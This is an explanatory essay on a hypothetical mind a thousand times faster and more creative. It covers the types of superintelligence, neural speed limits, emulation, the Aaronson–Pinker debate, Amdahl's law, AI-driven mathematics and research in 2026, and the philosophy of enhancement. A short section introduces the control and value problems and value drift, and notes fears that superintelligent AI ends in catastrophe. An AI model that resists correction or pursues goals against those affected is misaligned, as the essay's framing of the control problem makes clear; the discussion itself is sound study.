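# Would a thousandfold increase in intelligence be safe or desirable, and what does the answer imply for superintelligent AI?

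## What would a mind a thousand times faster and more creative be?

Superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The idea entered serious discussion in the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and argued that it would end the human era.

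Most of this discussion concerns machines, but this thought experiment starts from a person. A particular woman, with her own memories, character and values, comes to think a thousand times faster and far more creatively. This section calls the result the enhanced mind. A thousand is a round number, not a forecast, though Vinge also used it when he pictured a servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities. Starting from a person is useful because people know something about how humans behave when they gain power, grow lonely or change their minds, and much less about how a new kind of mind would behave.

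A mind a thousand times faster and more creative would be an extreme case of cognitive enhancement, which means raising the mental abilities of present or future people by any method. *Superintelligence*, a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), lists familiar methods such as education, infant nutrition, sleep and notepads alongside drugs and genetic engineering.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

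The most widely used classification of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose definitions Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

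*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, distinguishes between baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. Speed and numbers are easy to confuse because both raise output. But a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding people helps when the work can be divided into parts, but they then have to spend time talking to each other.

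Bostrom's categories describe what a mind can do directly, but he thought each kind could eventually produce the others. A mind that is only faster, for example, might design a better one given enough time. The enhanced mind is a speed superintelligence by stipulation, but it is a collective one only if somebody copies it. Whether it is also a quality superintelligence depends on what "more creative" means, which is harder to define than "faster".

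### A thousand times faster

Speed has a clear meaning because there is a clock to compare it with. Subjective time is time as the fast mind lives it, as opposed to time on an outside clock. At a thousandfold speed-up the conversion is multiplication by a thousand:

| Outside clock | Subjective time |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | nearly 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
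| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

A mind a thousand times faster would complete a forty-year career in about two weeks and a four-year doctorate in about a day and a half. If it still needed eight hours of sleep by its own clock, that would take 29 seconds of ordinary time.

To a mind a thousand times faster, the outside world would seem nearly to stop. Bostrom gives the example, reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, of a friend dropping a teacup, which would take several hours to reach the carpet for a mind running at ten thousand times human speed. A one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is more accurate, but even at a thousand times human speed the fall would seem to take seven and a half minutes. Conversation would also be very slow. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would deliver one word every six or seven subjective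 minutes, and a person who took a minute to answer a question would keep the enhanced mind waiting for nearly 17 subjective hours.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues that if a mind and its surroundings speed up together, nobody inside notices any change. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation and makes better decisions as measured by the outside clock, but it receives fewer observations per subjective hour. "A thousand times faster" therefore specifies the rate of thought exactly, but not how much the extra thought is worth.

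### A thousand times more creative

Unlike speed, creativity has no agreed unit of measurement. Bostrom's essay counts it as one part of intelligence, along with social intuition and wisdom, which have no agreed units either.

A test score a thousand times higher would not establish a thousandfold increase in intelligence, because the ratio between two scores depends on the scale. Hutter's discussion of chess illustrates this. Suppose a program's score, *I*, runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect play. Another scale, 1/(1 − *I*), ranks every program in the same order. If a program improves from 0.5 to 0.9995, its score roughly doubles on the first scale, but on the second the same improvement takes it from 2 to 2,000, a thousandfold gain. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible for chess, but that is a judgement about what the numbers ought to mean, and no measurement settles it.

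Calling the enhanced mind far more creative could mean at least three things, and they describe quite different minds.

"More creative" could mean having *more ideas per hour*. A novelist who has one good plot a year would have a thousand. This is only speed superintelligence, and a collective superintelligence, such as a large enough crowd of novelists, could produce as many. On this reading, "and more creative" adds nothing to "a thousand times faster", since any mind that runs faster has its ideas faster.

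Being more creative could mean having *better ideas*, so that the typical idea is as good as the best that humans now have. Improving the whole range of ideas in this way would be quality superintelligence, of a kind still continuous with human talent. Speed can provide part of this improvement, because a mind with more ideas can discard more of them, but the gain is modest if the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of a thousand ideas then lies, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thinker who already picks the best of a thousand therefore gains only about 1.6 standard deviations from having a thousand times as many ideas, and only if she can recognise the best one. The gain is larger if brilliant ideas are more common than a bell curve implies.

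*Ideas no human could have.* A mind with such ideas would be a quality superintelligence in the full sense, and speed alone may never produce one. Vinge, who called merely fast thinking "weak superhumanity", asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of it would yield a single human insight. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not prove that a mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's. Humans have writing, mathematics and the habit of building on other people's work, and nobody knows whether these would let us eventually reach any idea that a better mind could. An argument about the enhanced mind may therefore be sound for a fast human but have little bearing on a mind of a different order.

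### Routes to such a mind, and why biology is slow

Writers discuss four main routes to such a mind. In gene selection and editing, doctors choose among embryos or alter their DNA so that the children have more capable brains. A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a computer, usually through electrodes. An emulation, also called an upload, is a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer. AI is a mind that engineers build or train without copying anyone's brain, so it could match an enhanced human mind in ability without ever having been a person.

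The first two routes keep the biological brain, which cannot go a thousand times faster. Bostrom put the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second, against some two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeat the comparison but caution that clock speed does not by itself measure performance and that brains do far more in parallel than chips do. Neurons still have a maximum firing rate, however. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) measured it in cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. The researchers gave the fastest type of cell more and more current until its signals began to fail. The highest sustained rate averaged 338 spikes a second across 92 human cells. A thousandfold speed-up would require 338,000 spikes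 a second, or one every three microseconds, but a single spike in these cells lasts about 270 microseconds.

Energy is also limited. According to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, the brain's supply can support, on average, less than one spike per second from each neuron in the human cortex, so most cells must stay quiet most of the time.

The brain's wiring also limits its speed. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex*, calculates that doubling the speed of signals in grey matter would require axons (the fibres that carry the signals) four times as thick and about four times the energy. If thickness grows with the square of speed, a thousandfold gain would require axons a million times thicker. Those of the main excitatory cells in the cortex are 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres across, so each would have to be 20 to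 30 centimetres across, wider than a human head.

Better genes would therefore have to work with much the same cells at much the same speed. But these figures don't rule out an improvement in the quality of thought.

Brain-computer interfaces add fast electronics, but the delay lies in the brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that when people type, move, perceive or remember, they determine the outcome of the task at only about 10 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers contest that figure, though it too places the step-by-step stage of human thought in the tens of bits per second. More electrodes can read the brain more accurately and spare a paralysed person the effort of moving, but Jiang argues that they do little to make the next thought form sooner. The brain's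 timing also seems tied to the body it controls. Over evolution, mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms hardly changed, possibly because muscles did not get any faster. Hutter adds that if a brain joined to a computer became vastly more capable, nearly all the growth would be in the artificial part, and the biological part would become superfluous. The person would then in effect have taken one of the other two routes.

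Emulation and AI escape these limits because they run on chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to end in catastrophe, estimate the possible speedup in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to their 2025 book. They compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which they take to fire about a hundred times a second. Even if reproducing one spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the electronic version would run 10,000 times faster. They offer this as an indication of what physics allows, and they leave out the computation needed to decide whether a neuron should fire.

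Hardware that fast exists for small networks. Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues ran five experiments on BrainScaleS-2, a chip whose circuits imitate neurons at 1,000 times biological speed (*Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate*, 2019). Each chip has 512 neurons (*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2022). An older version typically runs at 10,000 times biological speed. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports that it fits some 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses, the connections between neurons, on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so matching it would take more than two million such wafers, all exchanging signals without delay.

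Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores. They derived the model from magnetic resonance scans, which cannot show individual synapses, so it matches a human brain in size but does not copy any particular person's. Simulations on this scale tend to be slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that even a model of a single human hemisphere, with only millions of neurons, needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of brain activity. That takes roughly a quarter of an hour, which is more than ninety times slower than real time.

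Copying a human brain is a further obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, not just the behaviour. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The field is far from meeting that standard. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, which have about 140,000 neurons, but as of 2025 nobody had recorded the individual spikes of even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A thousandfold human mind on a computer is therefore physically credible but still a long way off.

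### Values, control and three separate questions

Speed and creativity describe a mind's abilities but not how it will use them. The terms for discussing that use come mostly from work on AI. Alignment is the match between what a mind pursues and what the people affected by it want or would endorse. The value problem is whether a very capable mind will want what is good for others. The control problem is whether others can correct or stop a mind more capable than they are. Good recognized the control problem at the outset, writing that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's essay emphasizes the value problem and whether designers manage to give the first such system "human-friendly" goals.

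An enhanced human seems to start with an advantage, since she already has human values. Two processes could erode it. Value drift is gradual change in what a mind cares about as it learns, gets older or is altered. Everyone's values drift somewhat, but hers would have about 19 years to drift in each week that passes for everyone else. Distribution shift is a move into situations unlike those that shaped a mind's judgement. For example, a woman who learned fairness among equals would have no practice in being fair to people who, at her speed, seem to take about two hours to finish a sentence.

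Discussions of the thousandfold mind often treat three separate questions as one: whether the change would be good for the person, whether it would be safe for everyone else, and what either answer shows about AI. The answers can differ, since a change that was good for her could still endanger others. Vinge took up all three questions in another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993). He wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with its earlier self. He also feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. But he thought a machine built from scratch might be much more benign than a creature with that ancestry. If he was right, some of the danger in the enhanced mind comes from her being human, and an AI need not share it. Her affection for other people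 also comes from being human, so an AI might lack that too.

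## How much more could such a mind achieve?

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would not necessarily get a thousand times as much done. Some work is nearly all thought, but other work is mostly waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover or colleagues to reply, and faster thinking does not shorten the wait. The gain therefore depends on how much of a task is thinking, and on whether one person's extra centuries of thought would keep yielding new ideas.

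### Einstein at a thousand times normal speed

Both issues came up in a 2022 debate between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker doubted that "superintelligence" means anything. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On that definition, a basketball strategy that is clever for a player who wants to win is stupid for one who wants to lose. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and there is no single quantity that a machine could have much more of.

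Aaronson said he had no definition to offer, so he gave an example. Suppose a computer simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, since the ten years between the two theories would shrink to about three and a half days. In a year it would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI this way. But he argued that if a computer can reproduce what a brain does, then at least one thing that nearly everyone would call superintelligent is possible, and only the engineering remains in doubt.

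Pinker replied that Einstein wasn't brilliant in many areas. He did poorly on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he held that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years. This is a fair point about breadth, but a mind with a thousandfold lead in physics alone would still transform physics. Aaronson had also added simulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, with thousands of copies all talking to one another. This makes his case much stronger, but it describes a collective superintelligence rather than a speed superintelligence. The enhanced mind is a single person, so the stronger case doesn't fully apply to it.

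Pinker also argued mathematically that a constant speed-up makes little difference to the search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit needed to write a theory down doubles the number of candidates, a searcher who had time to check every theory up to 100 bits long could, with a thousandfold speed-up (about 2¹⁰), check every theory up to 110 bits long. That is little help if the true theory takes 500 bits. Pinker concluded that science advances because good scientists look only in the tiny region where true theories are likely to be, and that this depends more on the quality of a mind than on its speed.

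In the comments below the debate, Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the premises. A simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and would also think faster. Aaronson granted that a thousand more years might have produced little more than Einstein achieved, but he called this a radical position, not the default.

Aaronson is right that an argument about blind search does not apply to Einstein, but his answer leaves open how well Einstein's shortcuts work on harder problems. If each discovery leaves harder problems behind, and their difficulty *for Einstein* also grows exponentially, a thousandfold speed-up again allows only a fixed number of further discoveries.

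Pinker and Aaronson were closer on experiments, though they disagreed about how much the wait for results would matter. Pinker wrote that science would not speed up as much as the scientists did, because theorists use data to decide where to look next, and particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials deliver data at a rate limited by the outside world. Aaronson had already conceded that his Einstein would face an excruciating wait for experimental results.

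They returned to the subject a month later in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker now compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can list and recognize those powers, but they correspond to no single mechanism, and nobody expects to meet someone who has them. Aaronson proposed a more definite idea, a mind whose understanding exceeds von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He saw no reason to think that such a mind was physically impossible. The width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory. The arguments in this second exchange concern quality superintelligence and don't depend on speed.

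Pinker's remarks on language models are out of date. He wrote them some months before ChatGPT appeared, and he was discussing GPT-3, a 2020 program that continued whatever text a user typed. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, and he doubted that larger versions would stop making silly mistakes. He also admitted that his intuitions about what such networks could do had already proved wrong. His arguments about search and experiment don't depend on these remarks.

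### Would one genius run dry?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who joined the discussion on Aaronson's blog, imagined speeding up not Einstein but a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejects special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Made a thousand times faster, this man would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough, yet his IQ may have been no lower than Einstein's. Davis inferred that speed has little to do with genius, so intuitions about a faster Einstein are unreliable too. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have finished the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but he saw no grounds for confidence about what would have come next.

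Davis held the same view of novels. He argued that a thousandfold Jane Austen might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but her next book would not have been *Emma*, because a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience. Aaronson asked what Davis would conclude if the simulated Austen did write a thousand more novels, and a jury of scholars who did not know which were the originals judged them as good or better. The question is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that this would happen.

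Davis's scientist is a useful warning because speed multiplies whatever a mind already does, including its mistakes. How far the warning applies to the enhanced mind depends on what "more creative" means. If it means only more ideas per hour, she could become a very productive version of the man of 1910, but if it means better ideas, she differs from him in exactly the way Davis thought important.

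Einstein's own life provides a little evidence. *Einstein-Years*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, notes that we already have 76 Einstein-years to study. In the early ones he transformed physics, but he then spent decades on a unified theory and, as far as the author knows, made no useful progress. The post argues that this was not because of old age but because genius is a fit between a person and a problem. Einstein had the right training, temperament and interests for relativity, and the same interests later led him into unproductive work. The author suspects that any such person, given a thousand years, would eventually stop making useful progress.

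Einstein is only one example, and his case has another possible explanation. Much of the evidence behind the Standard Model, the present theory of particles and forces, came from accelerators that started up after he died in 1955. In his last decades he may therefore have lacked data as much as ideas, which would support Pinker's point about experiments instead.

4gravitons concedes that this doesn't refute Aaronson's larger claim. Many physicists working over a century produced the Standard Model, which Einstein alone would not have done in the same time, so a simulated population that keeps producing new geniuses would avoid the problem. Aaronson agreed that his example was unfortunate if it suggested a lone genius working in isolation. The objection still applies to the enhanced mind, though. She could copy herself, but her copies would start with the same training and tastes, so they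 would offer less variety than the same number of strangers until their lives had diverged. Thinking faster would not supply the missing variety, and we don't know whether being more creative would.

### How much of the work is thinking?

The argument about experiments can be put into numbers with Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl inspired in the 1960s. It gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that goes on thinking. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster and everything else stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

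S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/1000)

The first term in the denominator is the time the rest of the work still takes, and the second is the reduced thinking time. The formula gives these results for four values of *p*. The examples are rough judgements about where each kind of work might fall.

| Share that is thinking (*p*) | Overall gain (S) | A ten-year project takes | Work that might lie near this value |
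|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 years | Drug development, with long waits for cells and patients |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1 year | Software that needs trials with real users |
| 0.99 | 91 | 40 days | Theoretical physics, with an occasional wait for data |
| 0.999 | 500 | 7 days | Pure mathematics |

When half the work is thinking, even infinitely fast thought could only double the pace, because the other half still takes as long as before. At the bottom of the table, where nearly all the work is thinking, even tiny delays matter. To get a 900-fold gain, someone with a 2,000-hour working year could spend only about 13 minutes of it on anything other than thinking. A human mathematician spends far longer than that typing, teaching and waiting for referees. A mathematician running on a computer might come close to a 900-fold gain, since she could write out her proofs as fast as she thinks.

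The law supports Pinker's claim that a thousandfold speed-up of scientists would not produce a thousandfold speed-up of science. But it treats the amount of non-thinking work as fixed, and a more creative scientist could reduce it. She might see which one of ten experiments was worth doing, or get more out of other people's published results. If thinking is half the work and she needs only a tenth of the experiments, her work would go about 20 times faster, rather than twice as fast. Pinker allowed for something like this when he wrote that strokes of genius can speed up discovery.

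Nobody knows how many experiments a better mind could do without. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, suggested that the number could be large. By his reckoning, the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a good enough mind could have found the theory 43 years early. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because physicists in 1862 had many puzzles to choose from and no way of knowing that this one would lead to a revolution. Still, the example shows that existing data can be enough for discoveries nobody has made yet, and a mind with a thousand years of reading time per year would be well placed to look for them.

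### What speed alone buys

The essayist Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, asks what people would do with extra time and nothing else. The chamber, which comes from a Japanese cartoon, lets two people live through a year while one day passes outside. Nothing can enter or leave until the year is over. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for this 365-fold speed-up.

A researcher inside the chamber who needs another book, a spare part or a reply to an email may have to wait most of a year. With no outsiders to criticize the work, a small group can follow a bad idea for months. Everyone inside also ages a year, so a person who earns a dozen doctorates there will have spent most of a life in what amounts to a prison cell. The chamber helps most in races, where being first is worth a great deal. A hedge fund might send in its analysts to beat its competitors, and a software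 company might clear a year's backlog of bugs overnight.

Gwern argues that an emulation escapes most of these limits. It can use the internet, although a page that loads in a second would seem to take about a quarter of an hour to a mind running a thousand times faster. It does not age, and it draws on the outside world's power stations and factories instead of bringing its own supplies. It can also work on something else while it waits. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss speed as "brains in a box" are picturing someone shut in the chamber.

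The ability to switch tasks considerably weakens the argument from Amdahl's law, which limits how soon one project can finish but not how many a person can have under way. If a drug needs five years of thinking followed by five years of trials, an enhanced researcher would finish the thinking in under two days of outside time, but the trials would still take five years. While they ran, she could do the thinking for other drugs. In the ten years that an ordinary researcher needs for one drug, she could complete about a thousand, even though each would still take just over five years.

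She would need a thousand laboratories to run the trials. Her output in such fields would therefore depend on how many people, instruments and factories she could use, and this dependence would give other people some power over her. She would depend on others much less in fields that need no laboratory, such as finance, software or writing.

Gwern adds that when people work with fast machines, the machine's part of a job shrinks towards zero time and the human part takes up nearly all of what is left. Anyone in a hurry then has a reason to replace the human with something faster, so the slow steps in a process do not always stay slow.

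### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of what thought alone can achieve, since it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the results. Nobody has sped up a human mathematician, but AI systems have produced new mathematics at an unprecedented pace.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in August an internal model solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Generating the text that it used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. On 28 August OpenAI began training another model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September this model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems.

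On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as a commercial chatbot uses in three hours. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that nearly all came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

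Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and many regard it as the most important in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). In 2022 Aaronson had listed proving this theorem among the achievements by AI that would suggest the future belonged more to AI than to people. He also listed designing new fusion reactors from a vague description and writing literary masterpieces by the thousand.

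These results count against Pinker's argument about search, at least in mathematics. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with length, and no blind search could have found ten important ones for $2,000, so the models must have learned where to search. But the results also support Pinker's view that quality matters more than speed, since GPT-3 running a thousand times faster would have proved none of these theorems.

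The August results also bear on the Einstein-years objection. One model made progress in group theory, geometry, coding theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography, a much wider range than a single human career usually covers. It had learned from the writings of a whole population of mathematicians, so it may be more like 4gravitons' simulated community than a simulated Einstein. An enhanced human could read the same literature, but with one person's habits of thought. Even the October model, however, produced nothing worth publishing on most of the problems it tried.

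Lean also changes the value of *p*. Experts usually need months to check an important proof, and that wait would limit even an infinitely fast mathematician. The Mathlib Initiative and the organization behind Lean confirmed the Riemann proof the day after its release, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. When a machine checks the proof, almost no step has to happen at human speed.

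Written out in ordinary form, the proof would run to some 60,000 pages, which would take a reader more than 16 years at ten pages a day. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that proofs which give nobody any insight are not mathematical progress. Mathematics belongs at the bottom of the table, with a gain in the hundreds, if the goal is to know that the theorem is true. The gain is far smaller if the goal is for people to understand why, because much of that work is reading and explaining. The enhanced mind could reach both goals for herself, since she could read the 60,000 pages in about six days, but other people would fall behind.

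### AI research in 2026

Research on AI itself is a harder test. Most of it happens on computers, but it needs experiments that use large amounts of scarce computing power.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organization. OpenAI did not expect progress to rise in proportion. It predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time and limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law implies. People still set the priorities and judged the results. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

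Agents have improved since then. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites OpenAI's November report, in which the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of that rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over. Results also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

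The best outside evidence on how much all this speeds up AI development overall concerns a different company, Anthropic. The evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

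By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighted by how long the work would take people. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26 percent had taken no time at all, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, most of the remaining gain probably came from AI helping with work that people still led, and some of it from causes other than AI.

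A doubling is far less than a thousandfold gain, but it does not show where the limit lies, because today's agents still fail at more than half of the longer tasks. If they learn to do nearly all of the thinking, computing power may be the main remaining constraint, and OpenAI already expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. An AI researcher with an enhanced mind would face the same constraint, since she could plan a year's worth of experiments in a morning but would still have to wait for the chips to run them.

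## Would it be good for the person who became it?

In philosophy, prudential value is how good something is for a person, leaving aside its effects on everyone else. Bostrom argues that a far more capable mind could have great prudential value. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who favours small enhancements, argues that one on this scale would make people lose much of what they care about.

### Goods that humans cannot yet appreciate

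In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond anything a present human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding well to people and events). The enhanced person is posthuman in cognition but may be no more able to enjoy life than anyone else. Bostrom claims that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way, but he doesn't claim that every such change would be good.

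Bostrom observes that talented people seem at least as eager to improve as untalented people. A gifted musician usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. He guesses that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where talent earns no money or applause. If people who know what it is like to have a high ability want more of it, more is probably worth having, and it would be odd if the benefit stopped exactly at the top of the present human range. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that the causation may run the other way, since people who badly want to be musical practise until they are.

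Bostrom's other argument is based on how little we know about posthuman lives. Suppose a tribe has always lived in a narrow valley, and a sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and a sea beyond it. The tribe could reasonably expect to find great riches somewhere out there. Similarly, far more kinds of life are open to posthumans than to humans, so they probably include some very good ones that we can't imagine, much as a child can't imagine romantic love. This supports Bostrom's modest claim. But they also include bad ones, and the argument gives no reason to think that a thousandfold speed-up leads to one of the better lives.

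### Agar's case for stopping early

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued that the value of an experience depends partly on the species of whoever has it, which gives humans a strong reason to remain human. His later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, accepts moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to the present human range. It rejects radical enhancement, which it defines as enhancement to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Blackford, *Destiny and Desire*, 2021). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar's examples include intellects a thousand times faster, more accurate, more insightful and more creative than any human's, which is very close to the enhanced mind considered here.

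Agar accepts that such intellects would speed up science and medicine, but he worries about what the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called internal goods. Prize money is external to chess, because a player could get money in other ways, but the pleasure of working out a plan exists only in playing. John Danaher, who wrote about the book, explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) that more ability never makes a person worse off if only external goods matter, but it can if internal goods matter too. For example, 100 extra IQ points might improve a life and 500 might make it worse.

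As evidence that the curve does turn down, Agar points to what people find interesting. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. Agar argues that amateurs still prefer to study Kasparov because they can imagine thinking as he does, and he once played at their level. Agar calls this accurate imagining veridical engagement. We can't engage with superhuman achievements this way, so from our current perspective they lack much of the value that human ones have.

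In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Danaher objects that this explains a quirk of human psychology without showing what people ought to value. He also doubts that radical cases are always hard to imagine. He can imagine sprinting and he can imagine running for hours, so he sees no reason why he couldn't imagine sprinting for hours. The same reasoning suggests that Agar's argument is weak against speed alone, because we could still follow a person's ordinary thoughts if she had them very quickly. The argument has more force against a quality superintelligence, whose thoughts we could follow no better than Deep Blue's calculations.

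Bostrom thinks the person would still enjoy what she used to enjoy, because people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still like folk songs. Bronstein (2010), in a *Book review* of *Humanity's End*, sides instead with Agar, pointing out that few humans take much joy in chimpanzee pastimes such as picking lice out of each other's hair. The Schoenberg example better fits a human who thinks faster, because the listener's mind has grown without becoming a different kind of mind.

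The enhanced woman could tell us afterwards whether her life had improved, but her testimony might not settle the matter. Bostrom gives such testimony weight. He notes that many able-bodied people think life with paraplegia would not be worth living, but most people who become paraplegic disagree, and they are in a better position to know. Agar's counterexample is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds but keep their memories. The converts insist that life has improved, although they can no longer love anyone. Their approval proves little, because the conversion produced it. People with paraplegia are more credible because they can still appreciate what they have lost. The enhanced woman's report would be most credible if she could return to ordinary speed, live there for a while, and compare.

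### The reversal test

Both philosophers depend on intuitions about lives that nobody has lived, and a liking for the familiar could distort those intuitions. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable service, 60 percent chose to keep it and 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58 percent chose to keep their service and 6 percent chose the more reliable one.

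"The Reversal Test" offers a way to detect status quo bias in debates about enhancement. Suppose a man believes that raising human intelligence would be bad on the whole. If asked whether lowering it would be good, he will almost certainly say no. He is then committed to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a typical curve are like that, so he needs to explain why we are at one. If he can't, he is probably just favouring what he is used to.

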